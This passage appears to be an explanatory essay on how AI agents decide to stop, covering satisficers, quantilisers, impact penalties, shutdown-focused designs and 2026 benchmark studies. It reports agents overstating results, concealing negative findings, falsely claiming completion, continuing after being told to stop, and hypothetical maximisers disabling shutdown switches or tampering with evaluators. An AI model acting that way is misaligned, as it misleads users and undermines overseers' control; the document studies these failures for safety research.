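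An agent that understands these opportunities won't necessarily take them. A comment on the forum post *AI X-risk >35%* compares it to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but may still choose to meditate. Whether an agent tampers with its evaluator depends on whether training has made it value approval or the work itself. Good performance when it has no chance to tamper doesn't show which of these it values.

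Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving AI systems what they want when those wants are easy to satisfy. An AI that already had its reward would have less reason to get it by cheating. Redwood Research accepts that such an AI might also try less hard, and that the method would not be safe for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

### Why an eradication commission can stop

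The commission that certified smallpox eradication faced the same kind of uncertainty as the broom. Its members could not completely rule out a surviving chain of infection, and another year of searching would have made one slightly less likely. But their task was to decide whether countries had searched well enough for at least two years, not to maximise the probability that smallpox was gone. Once they found the evidence sufficient, they could sign the certificate and stop.

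A wrong verdict would have embarrassed the commission's members, so they had a reason to be careful. But they had almost nothing to gain by raising the probability that they were right from 99.9% to 99.99%. Delay also did harm, because vaccination injured some people in the countries that continued it. A maximiser whose utility included those injuries might have stopped at about the same time. If there had been no downside to waiting, the maximiser would have continued, while the commission could still have stopped.

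The commission can safely ignore small doubts only if its rule is good, and the same two-year rule would nearly have missed the polio virus in Borno.

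## Designs meant to make an agent stop

Designers who want an agent to stop have to make at least one premise of the non-stopping argument false. They can change how the agent chooses, what its utility depends on, or which actions it can still take. Some of these changes make the agent stop without making it more likely that it has reached its goal.

The designs are easier to compare on a single task. Suppose an agent must clear an island of rats with drones that drop poisoned bait and search with cameras. After the last known rat dies, there is a 50% chance that others remain. Each search has an 80% chance of finding them and costs 50,000 dollars, and missed rats would cause 10 million dollars of avoidable damage. These figures come from the earlier stopping calculation, where the best time to stop was after four empty searches in a row. If a search finds rats, the agent must lay bait again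 and restart the count.

### Satisficing

A satisficing agent accepts any plan π whose expected utility reaches a threshold θ:

E[*U* | π] ≥ θ.

A threshold design drops the premise that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility. If utility is 1 for an island without rats and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of stopping is 96.2% after two searches that find no rats, so an agent with a threshold of 95% can stop there. That is too early, because a third search would still prevent an expected loss of about $308,000. With a threshold of 99.5%, the agent can stop after the fourth search, which is the right time.

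However, the rule allows the agent to stop but does not require it to. Baiting the whole island again or covering it with traps would also meet the threshold. Arbital notes the same problem with a broom whose goal is only a 95% chance of a full cauldron, which could still flood the workshop. The designer therefore has to add a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as taking the one that uses the least bait and equipment.

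*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) raises a more serious objection. A maximiser's decisions produce at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's, so a satisficer that can rewrite itself could meet its threshold by becoming a maximiser. This may be its simplest acceptable option if it finds rewriting itself easier than working out a good plan. The agent could also build a separate maximiser, which would keep running after the agent stopped.

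A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who is content with an expected nine paperclips. She enters a game in which she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expectation before the toss is 8.5, below her threshold. Refusing them, as a maximiser would, raises her expectation to nine, so she has to become a maximiser to meet her own standard. Another commenter replied that she could choose her whole strategy in advance and commit to refusing the nine without rewriting herself. Armstrong agreed, but took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser anyway.

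The objection doesn't show that every satisficer will build a maximiser. An agent that already meets its threshold has no reason to change. But the threshold doesn't rule out building a maximiser, and a rule that favours the least effort might encourage it.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different way of settling for less than the maximum, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts with a trusted distribution γ over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability and picks at random from what is left. If *M* is the expected utility at the cut-off, the probability of choosing action *a* is

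*Q*(*a*) = γ(*a*)/*q* if its expected utility is above *M*, and 0 if it is below.

The version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among actions exactly at the cut-off in proportion to γ. When *q* = 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution, and as *q* approaches 0, it comes closer to maximising.

The design's main attraction is a limit on harm that the designer forgot to mention. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. For any cost *c* that is never negative, it follows that

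E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*) = E_γ[*c*]/*q*.

If one human plan in a million would wipe out the island's seabirds, a quantilising agent with *q* = 0.1 would choose such a plan at most once in 100,000 times. Like a satisficing agent, it does not always take the best action. Quantilisation also addresses Armstrong's objection, because people rarely build maximisers to clear islands, so the agent would rarely build one.

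MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and stopping is a repeated decision. Suppose that after any silent search, 40% of human managers would order another and 60% would stop. An agent with *q* = 0.1 that chooses a whole plan at the start would stop after three silent searches 36% of the time, after four 38% of the time, and after five or more 26% of the time. But an agent that decides afresh after each search would never stop. It always ranks another search above stopping, and because 40% of managers would order one, the top tenth of the distribution contains only further searches. The cost guarantee also weakens, because a factor of ten at each of six decisions can multiply to a factor of a million.

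*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe even if nobody has inspected the apple picked. The safety comes from the trusted distribution that the options are drawn from. Choosing at random from the better options is not enough by itself, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers among the decision rules it analyses for power-seeking. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Managers of rat eradications could use records of earlier campaigns, but no such records exist for a task nobody has done before.

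It is also unclear how small *q* can safely be. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) discuss the closely related problem of training a model harder and harder on an imperfect measure of what its developer wants. If the measure's errors are more prone to extreme values than what it is meant to measure, stricter selection eventually makes the results worse. They argue that nobody can locate this point in advance, so developers should stop well short of it. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce their performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure.

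### Impact penalties

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when it changes the world in ways its task doesn't require. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced the best-known version, *attainable utility preservation*. It is based on the idea that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified that goal correctly.

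Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula. The designer picks *N* auxiliary goals and a baseline action *a*₀, such as doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀),

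where *R* is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. If dropping bait changed these scores to 6 and 11, the total change would be 5, and the penalty would be λ × 5/20, or 0.25λ. The rise from 10 to 11 counts as well as the fall, so the agent also pays for gaining power.

With the penalty, acting can itself lower the agent's utility, which no longer depends only on the end state. The agent still might not stop. Photographing the island with a drone barely changes what the agent could achieve, so it could keep searching forever with almost no penalty. This would be harmless except that each search costs 50,000 dollars, which the owner would have to account for separately. But killing every rat is a large change, so a high λ could prevent the agent from dropping any bait.

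Overman and Bayati point out that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. It also requires calculating every *Q*ᵢ. They replace these values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models, and adjust λ after each action:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed after action *t*, α is the acceptable average and η is the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises after harmful actions and falls after safe ones. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had deliberately misaligned, and the rate of violations came close to the chosen target.

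This works if someone observes the harm soon after it happens. A surviving rat produces no immediate sign of harm, so λ would keep falling while the rats bred. The guarantee also applies only to an average, so it offers little protection when a single mistake could wipe out a bird species.

### Fixed limits

The simplest rule is to stop at time *T*, after *N* steps, or when spending reaches *B*. The agent can't act after the limit, so it is no longer true that another useful action is always available. Unlike the other designs so far, this rule works however the agent makes decisions, provided that the agent can't change the limit.

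The limit guarantees that the agent will stop, but not that it will finish the task. If the rat agent is limited to four searches, it gets the evidence it needs only if all four find no rats. There is a 50% chance that rats remain at the start, and four searches would almost certainly find them, so about half the time the agent reaches its limit without that evidence. A limit of 20 searches would usually be enough, but an agent with no other reason to stop would use all 20, even on an island with no rats. A limit therefore works best as a backstop for another rule, and the agent's final report should state which of the two ended the work.

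Developers can also limit how far ahead an agent learns to plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes *myopic training*, in which outcomes beyond a set horizon have no effect on what the agent learns. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with feedback from an overseer, prevented language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps. On the island, a short horizon could make the agent stop too early. If outcomes after the first month don't affect training, the agent gets no credit for preventing the rats from returning a year later, unless the overseer takes that into account.

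### No preference between shorter and longer runs

An agent that would keep working forever is less of a problem if it doesn't resist being switched off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a one-month run that ends without rats to a one-month run that ends with them, but has no preference between any one-month run and any one-year run.

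Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two jobs will choose whichever pays a dollar more, but someone with no preference between a career in law and one in music may still have none after a dollar is added to either. The difference matters because an indifferent agent would start to resist shutdown as soon as a longer run became slightly better.

Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the agent will act as if it could not affect the probability of each run length. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will switch off the rat agent after one month, and otherwise it runs for a year. Its chance of success is 60% in a short run and 99% in a long one. Disabling the switch would cut the chance of early shutdown to 1%, but it would also use up equipment and lower the agent's chances of success to 59% in a short run and 98% in a long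 one.

| Option | Short run | Long run | Value to an ordinary maximiser | Value with run lengths weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 60% | 99% | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Disable the switch | 59% | 98% | 0.976 | 0.785 |

The ordinary maximiser disables the switch. Thornley's agent leaves it alone, because disabling it makes both kinds of run slightly worse.

Critics of incomplete preferences object that an agent with them can make a series of trades that leaves it with an option it likes less than one it had before. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. A bigger limitation is that the agent still maximises within a run of any given length. It tries to make success as likely as possible, so it searches until someone switches it off. If it also cares what happens on the island after shutdown,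 it may leave machines behind to continue the search.

### Shutdown as the final goal

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. In the simplest version, utility is 1 if the agent has been shut down and 0 otherwise. People control the switch and use it when the agent has completed a useful task, so the agent does the task in order to be shut down.

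The agent's utility no longer depends on whether the rats are gone, so the premise that utility depends only on the task's end state no longer holds. The agent may also be unsure whether shutdown will succeed, but it can't act on that doubt once it is off. If its goal were to *stay* off, the problem would return, because it could always make a restart slightly less likely by damaging its own hardware or threatening the people who might restart it.

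One weakness is that the agent may have easier ways to get switched off than finishing the task. The rat agent might start poisoning seabirds, or send a false report that the island is clear. Goldstein and Robinson consider such manipulation less dangerous than the behaviour of an agent that wants to keep running, because an agent that misbehaves to get shut down reveals that it is dangerous and is then switched off. This argument is weaker for the false report than for the poisoned seabirds, which are conspicuous. A convincing false report looks the same as success, and the agent would have good reason to send one if the inspectors were easy to fool.

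### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that developers should build AI systems that are certain to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation, so a single pass always ends. Software can also cut off a language model's text after a set number of steps. But the loop that makes the model an agent may still run forever, even though each call ends. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a counter for the whole system, or a built-in parameter that forces the model into a final state after a finite number of steps.

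They also propose a utility function with a time penalty,

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and the cost *C*(*t*) keeps rising until it exceeds every possible reward. One suggestion is *C*(*t*) = α*e*^(β*t*). If the largest reward is 1,000, α is 1 and β is 0.1, the cost passes the reward after 69 steps.

The counter limits how many actions the agent can take, so it ends the run whatever the agent's goals are. The penalty lowers *U* as the agent keeps acting, so it has an effect only if the agent actually maximises *U*. If the penalty covers only the agent's own running time, the agent might also halt after building a second machine to continue the work. Melo and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the penalty a mathematical guarantee of halting.

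Their argument for halting relies on two results from computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Rice's theorem extends this impossibility to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it eventually reports that its task is complete. If such a checker existed, it could be used to find out whether any program *M* halts on input *w*. A new program would first run *M* on *w* and then send a completion report, so it would send the report if and only if *M* halts. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

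The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a particular program can still be proved to halt, and the proof is easy if the program has a fixed step limit. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem can't in general be used to settle whether a machine has traits such as being moral or contained, so deciding such questions may be possible.

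A machine that is guaranteed to halt can still take too long. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of something like 2⁸⁰ steps, but a machine performing a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to reach it. A useful limit has to be far lower. They also accept that a machine that always halts can still do the wrong thing, and suggest a filter that checks each output against the input and replaces any unacceptable output with a safe one. For the island, such a filter could block an order to bait a seabird colony. It could not verify a report that the rats are gone, because that depends on the state of the island and not only on the agent's input and output.

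### BioBlue: keeping a quantity within bounds

All these proposals assume that developers can make an agent follow the rule they have chosen. In BioBlue, Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested the simpler question of whether language models stop adding to a quantity when they have enough. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times on each test, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model saw the current numbers and a reward that correctly reflected the goal.

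| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one quantity near a target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent quantities | Both often pushed one quantity far past its target |
| Diminishing returns | Divide effort between two goals, each worth less the more it has received | Both often put everything into one goal |
| Renewable resource | Harvest food without stopping it from growing back | One model took too much, the other too little |

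The failures usually began after a period of good play. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both quantities within about ten units of their targets for about the first 40 steps shown, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 220 units too high. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort sensibly at first, but from step 11 worked on only one goal. A hint about balance improved the results on that test but did not eliminate the failures.

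In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini was already 287 units over one target when it began adding 10, then 15, 20 and 25 units. By step 99 it was adding 325 and was almost 11,000 units over. An agent trying to make the number as large as possible would have had no reason to climb in steps of five, and the model's rewards showed that it was doing badly. The model was probably continuing the pattern in its own earlier answers. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose this explanation in a later version of their abstract, though they can't explain why the problem appears only when there are several goals.

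If a model is copying its own recent actions, ordinary software that blocks any addition above the target would help, and starting each step with a shorter history might, but changing the model's stated utility function won't. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, doesn't establish how common the failures are, because it gives selected examples and no overall failure rates. It explains that averages would hide the pattern, since the failures start at different times and can favour either goal.

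Overuse can also arise when several agents share a resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language-model agents draw on one energy reserve that can regenerate or be overdrawn. Each agent's only instruction is to keep itself running, and the agents can't communicate. The study treats self-defeating overuse as a failure of coordination. On that view, limits on individual agents would prevent it only if the limits together stayed within what the reserve could supply.

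### The island under each design

For the rat agent, the same design can stop too early or too late depending on its settings.

| Design | When the search ends | Compared with four silent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, 95% threshold | After two silent searches, if it prefers the least effort | Too early |
| Satisficer, 99.5% threshold | After four, on the same condition | On time |
| Quantiliser, whole plan chosen at the start | After three or four in most cases | About right |
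| Quantiliser, new choice after each search | Never, in the example above | Too late |
| Impact penalty | Possibly never, if searching changes little | Too late, or no bait dropped at all |
| Fixed limit or counter of four searches | After four, whatever they find | On time in about half of cases, otherwise too early |
| No preference between run lengths | When someone switches the agent off | Depends on that person |
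| Shutdown as the final goal | When the inspectors are convinced | Too early if they are easy to fool |

The satisficer with the higher threshold stops on time only because someone worked out the costs beforehand and chose the threshold to match. It also relies on the estimate that each search finds 80% of surviving populations. If the rats live in caves that the drones can't enter, the agent's calculation will still reach 99.5%, and it will stop too early.

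Rats can also come back on a supply boat. An agent that has halted, been shut down or reached its limit will not detect them, and neither will a satisficer or quantiliser that has finished its plan. Thornley's agent would keep monitoring until someone switched it off. An agent with an impact penalty might keep searching indefinitely, and each search costs 50,000 dollars.

The owner could instead let the agent stop and arrange the monitoring separately. A ranger could check traps at the landing place, and a scheduler could start a new agent twice a year for a single search with its own spending limit. Each agent would have a task it could finish. The schedule would continue until a person decided to end it, and that person would need to know how likely rats were to return.

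## How present AI agents decide that they are done

Of these designs, only the fixed limit is common in the software that runs today's agents, and developers mostly add it as a backstop. A run normally ends because of something the model writes.

### Where the stop signal comes from

Developers usually build an agent with a framework, a software library that runs the model in a loop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), a survey completed in September 2026, examines how 17 widely used frameworks determine after each turn whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision depends on a signal from the model. In three, it depends on ordinary code or a counter. The documentation for the remaining framework, CrewAI, doesn't explain how a run normally ends.

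| What ends the run | Examples | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model replies without requesting an action | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK | The model asked for nothing more |
| The model calls a special "finish" tool | smolagents, AutoGPT | The model declared the task complete |
| The model writes an agreed phrase | CAMEL, AutoGen | The same |
| The developer's own code signals the end | LlamaIndex, Dify | A condition chosen by the developer holds |
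| The run reaches a step limit | Semantic Kernel (5 by default) | The allowance is used up |

Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks to cover different kinds of software, so the count doesn't show how common each rule is among all agents. Many frameworks also combine a signal from the model with a step limit.

A reply that doesn't request an action is weak evidence of completion, because the model may only have paused to explain itself or ask a question. OpenHands, a system for coding agents that Wang and colleagues examined separately, still marks such a run as "finished", which its code defines as having completed the task. A different part of the program assigns the status for agents that are stuck.

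A model calls a finish tool to declare that its task is done, but the tool doesn't check whether it is. In one run on a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.5 was supposed to restore a phone's data speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The last measurement was 27.5, but the model called the finish tool anyway, and the software ended the run.

Both signals therefore reflect the model's own judgment, even when that judgment is well founded. A step limit involves no judgment about whether the task is done, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a "backstop, not evidence of task completion".

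### Two ways to get the ending wrong

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define the two termination errors by what the agent does. In *premature termination*, the agent stops before the task is complete. In *missed termination*, which they call "termination miss", it keeps taking steps after the task is complete. They list a *step loop*, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without a reason, as a separate failure because an agent can get stuck in one whether or not it has finished the task.

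An agent stops prematurely if the end state does not hold when it stops. It misses termination if it keeps working after the end state first holds. Under a strict reading, the second definition counts even a sensible final check as missed termination, so in practice someone has to judge which extra steps were unnecessary.

An agent can miss the right moment to stop and then stop with the task undone, all in one run. For example, it might finish a document, keep editing, delete a paragraph by mistake and stop without restoring it.

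These definitions don't mention belief, whereas Cohen and Levesque's committed agent drops a goal only once it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. This matters because a language model can stop without claiming either. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to carry out a six-stage research project by itself. It wrote a hypothesis, announced that it had completed the first stage and ended with "Ready for your next instruction". The run lasted four turns and about 65 seconds, and produced no experiment or report. The agent had reported only the first stage as complete, but it stopped as if someone were there to reply.

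An agent can also stop because it wrongly concludes that a task is impossible. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy et al., 2026), a study of desktop software, describes an agent that had to set custom margins in Microsoft Word. The agent failed to find the setting and reported that no such option existed.

### How often each error happens

The clearest figures on stopping too early come from the same customer-service benchmark. In one version, an agent works through 114 telephone-service tasks without a customer and ends each run by calling the finish tool. The benchmark then checks the state of the simulated phone and account. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of the tasks (55%) after ending the run itself, and the newer GPT-5.5 on 30 (26%). In each of these runs the model stopped without reaching the required result, though it may have given up rather than falsely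 believed it had succeeded.

A separate trial suggests that many agents that stop early do not falsely claim success. Eight models attempted 12 tasks six times each under different stopping rules. Under a rule that ended the agent's turn whenever it didn't request an action, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted. Under another rule, the software checked each message for a marker giving the current stage of the task. Only 1.6% of those runs ended with a false report of completion, but 22.7% ended because the model left out the marker. The task completion rate was also 13 percentage points lower than under the simpler rule, so asking a model for more explicit reports can make its work worse.

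Wang and colleagues also tested whether models can track their own progress. They told each model to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage, and worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation. The table gives the share of correct tags for four successive OpenAI models. For the last two, the researchers first removed extra formatting that their software could not read.

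| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The older models usually lagged behind events. Among the models that did worst partway through, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage that was already over, and 10–18% marked the task complete too soon. GPT-6 Astra never marked a task complete too soon, but it often failed to report that a task was complete. It may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved, which would be reasonable in customer service even though the benchmark counts it as an error.

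A small change in the situation can make false completion reports much more common. In scripted conversations, researchers removed a tool the model needed and stated that another system would handle the remaining step. The task was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The models may have been reporting only that their own part was over. If so, a user who takes "completed" to mean the whole task is done will be misled.

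Kodandaram and colleagues studied real requests from eight blind people, who used an agent based on GPT-5 for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs. The researchers later repeated the commands with four other models. GPT-5 fully succeeded on 52.5% of commands and the others on fewer. In 2,148 attempts across the five models, the agent completed at least one necessary step but not the whole task, and 410 of these attempts (19.1%) involved a termination failure. For GPT-5 alone, 76 of 431 did (17.6%).

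This category combines stopping too early, continuing without any useful effect and repeating the same action, so it doesn't show which is most common. The 410 attempts are only 6.5% of all attempts, although that share leaves out termination errors in attempts that failed completely. In one recorded failure, an agent had to add a sheet to an Excel workbook. It added the sheet but didn't signal that it was done, then spoiled the completed task by repeatedly pressing the button and creating unwanted sheets.

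Early stopping seems to be a small part of what goes wrong in longer research projects. Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks each and recorded 12,712 problems. Stopping early, fiddling with minor settings and sticking to a failed approach together made up about 3% of these problems. Most of the agents reached the end of the project, but their results didn't justify their conclusions.

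### When the procedure is complete but the goal is not

An agent can carry out every required step and still leave the goal unmet. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems as personal assistants in eight simulated lives of 60 days each. Each life contained 24 problems for the assistant to discover and resolve, such as an insurer listing a premium as unpaid when an earlier bank receipt showed it had been paid. The systems resolved between 23.6% and 61.6% of the problems.

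In 122 cases that involved several parties, the assistant had the right facts, consulted everyone it needed to, obtained permission and carried out an accepted action before the deadline. In 28 of these cases (23%), it still didn't achieve the outcome. In one of the 28, a letter granted a mortgage customer a pause in payments, but the bank still planned to collect the full instalment. A checklist of steps would have looked much the same for this run and a successful one. In the successful run, the assistant asked the responsible office to apply the pause. In the failed run, it treated the letter as having settled the matter and proposed to pause the payment itself.

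Judging that a task is done by the actions an agent has taken resembles the early smallpox campaign, when officials counted vaccinations while people still caught the disease. It is easy to confirm from a log that the agent contacted the bank, but the user needs the bank to have changed the payment.

*OptionWorld* also reports how often assistants failed to stop once an operation was complete, which is rarely measured. In the runs of five of the systems, assistants tried to repeat an operation 106 times after being told it was complete. These repeats occurred in 69 of 2,880 attempts to resolve a problem, or 2.4%, and Gemini accounted for 59 of the 69. In one run, Gemini carried out an action on day 6, received confirmation on day 7 and then tried to reuse the same permission on days 7, 9 and 13. The simulation rejected these repeats, so they did little harm, but a real payment system might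 have paid three more times.

### Reports that overstate success

When an agent finishes a task, the user often sees only its final report. Fei and colleagues compared such reports with the code, data and logs behind them. In 78.1% of runs, the agent exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results. In 82.5%, it identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but submitted the report without correcting the flaw.

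One agent compared a simple method of forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network and found the simple method 22.4% better, but the network had barely learned anything. In its review, the agent wrote that the comparison was "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network would have taken a one-line change, but the agent instead opened the abstract with the 22.4% improvement.

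Another AI system assigned these labels. On a sample of 50 runs, it agreed fairly well with human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are uncertain because nobody reported its accuracy for each type of failure. Such judgements are hard to automate. In Bi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 working alone correctly diagnosed only about 18% of agent failures.

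### Goal modes

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave their coding agents a *goal mode*, in which the user states a goal once and the agent keeps starting new turns until the goal is met. OpenAI added its version to Codex on 30 April and made it generally available on 21 May (Vaughan, 2026, *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*). Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the two companies had released the same command days apart but "reached entirely different conclusions about who gets to declare 'done.'"

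In Anthropic's Claude Code, the user writes a condition, such as that all tests in a certain folder pass. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn the software sends this condition and the conversation so far to a separate evaluator, by default a small model called Haiku. The evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- *Not yet met*: the agent starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
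- *Met*: the software clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- *Impossible*: the software clears the goal and records it as failed.

The last two correspond to the beliefs that let Cohen and Levesque's agent drop a goal, except that another model now has to form them.

The evaluator sees only the conversation. It can read test results that the agent has printed there, but it can't run the tests, open a file or look for anything the agent has left out. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose one measurable end state, say how the agent should prove it and list anything that must not change. Like a smallpox commission that reads a country's file in the capital and never visits a village, the evaluator can detect that a record is incomplete or doesn't support the claim, but it can't discover a case that the record omits. If the condition were that a search for the leaked password finds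 no copies, the evaluator would accept a printed empty list even if copies remained in scanned images.

A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but even this limit depends on the evaluator, which judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached it. If the agent has, the condition as written is met, so Claude Code may record the goal as achieved even if some tests still fail.

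In Codex, the model doing the work also decides when it is finished. OpenAI's *Prompting* describes the goal text as both the agent's starting instruction and its standard for completion. Vaughan's *Codex CLI /goal* (2026) describes how, after each turn, the software prompts the model to break the goal into testable parts and check each against files, command output or test results. The software also instructs the model not to rely on indirect signs of success. This is a step towards requiring evidence that the goal has been met, but the same model still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

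Codex can inspect the files, but it may repeat a mistake it made while doing the work. Claude Code's evaluator hasn't done the work, so it has no earlier conclusion to bias its judgment, but it sees only what the working model shows it. Users can get closer to combining direct inspection with independent judgment by having Claude Code run their own script after each turn. This suits tests better than questions of taste or design.

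Codex handles limits more clearly. If the agent uses up its budget of tokens (the units of text that models process), it gets a final instruction to summarise its progress and the remaining work. *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) lists "budget_limited" as a separate status from "achieved", so a user can tell an agent that ran out of tokens from one that judged its goal achieved.

### Is endless work a problem yet?

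AI agents today appear to stop too early more often than they continue after finishing. GPT-5.5 ended about a quarter of its telephone-service tasks without the required result, while the assistants in *OptionWorld* repeated completed operations in about 2% of cases. These tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and they make failures to stop easier to overlook, because step limits cut off runs that might have continued and most benchmarks check only the final result. Of the 69 *OptionWorld* cases with repeated operations, 40 still counted as successes.

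Some models have also kept working on an unfinished task after someone told them to stop.

Present agents seldom show the behaviour theorists worried about, in which an agent keeps working because it can never be certain of success. Many of the research agents wrote down a serious doubt about their results and stopped anyway, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with budget left would have tried to resolve it. The agents that did overrun don't fit the theory well either. More Excel sheets could not have made success more likely, and Gemini already had confirmation that its action was complete. These failures look more like the repetitive behaviour in the BioBlue tests than like excessive caution.

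This could change as developers try to correct early stopping. GPT-6 Astra is slow to report completion, which would keep an agent running if its loop depended on that report. Goal modes also repeatedly instruct the agent to continue, rather than letting it stop after a single decision. Claude Code ends the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool, but this safeguard doesn't stop an agent that keeps using tools. If the agent's stopping condition can never be met and the evaluator doesn't recognise this, the agent could continue until the user intervenes or the account runs out of credit.

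## What verifying completion would require

Asking an agent to check its own work is not enough. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 command-line tasks that an agent running the model Kimi K3 failed. In 35 of them the agent ended with a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified all the requirements. Wang and colleagues conclude from their own tests that software should not rely on such reports alone to decide whether a run continues. In 2026 several researchers built *completion gates*, which let a run end as complete only if evidence other than the agent's word supports the claim.

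### Evidence-carrying termination

One of the most precise designs is *evidence-carrying termination*. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, applies it to agents that answer questions by calling tools such as databases. Suppose an agent has to report how much a shop's sales rose from March to April. The method uses three records:

- The *contract* lists the answers the task requires, the shop and months they must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. The agent doesn't write it.
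- The *ledger* contains receipts for the agent's tool calls. Trusted software records what the agent asked for, what came back, whether the call succeeded, and which shop and period it covered.
- The *certificate* is the agent's claim to be finished. For each answer, it gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that connects them. Here the value might be 600, supported by receipts for 4,000 in March and 4,600 in April and a subtraction.

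An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then checks that:

1. the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, using short codes computed from their contents that would change if anyone altered them;
2. it contains every required answer and no forbidden extras;
3. every receipt it cites exists and comes from a successful, validated call;
4. the receipts cover the right shop and months;
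5. the contract allows the calculation;
6. repeating the calculation gives the claimed value, within the contract's tolerance.

If every check passes, the program returns "complete" and the run can end. If any check fails or the program hits an error, it returns "continue" with a code for the reason, and the agent goes back to work. A certificate that cited another shop's March sales would fail the fourth check even if the answer happened to be right. A failed check doesn't show that the task is impossible, so deciding when the agent is stuck requires a separate rule.

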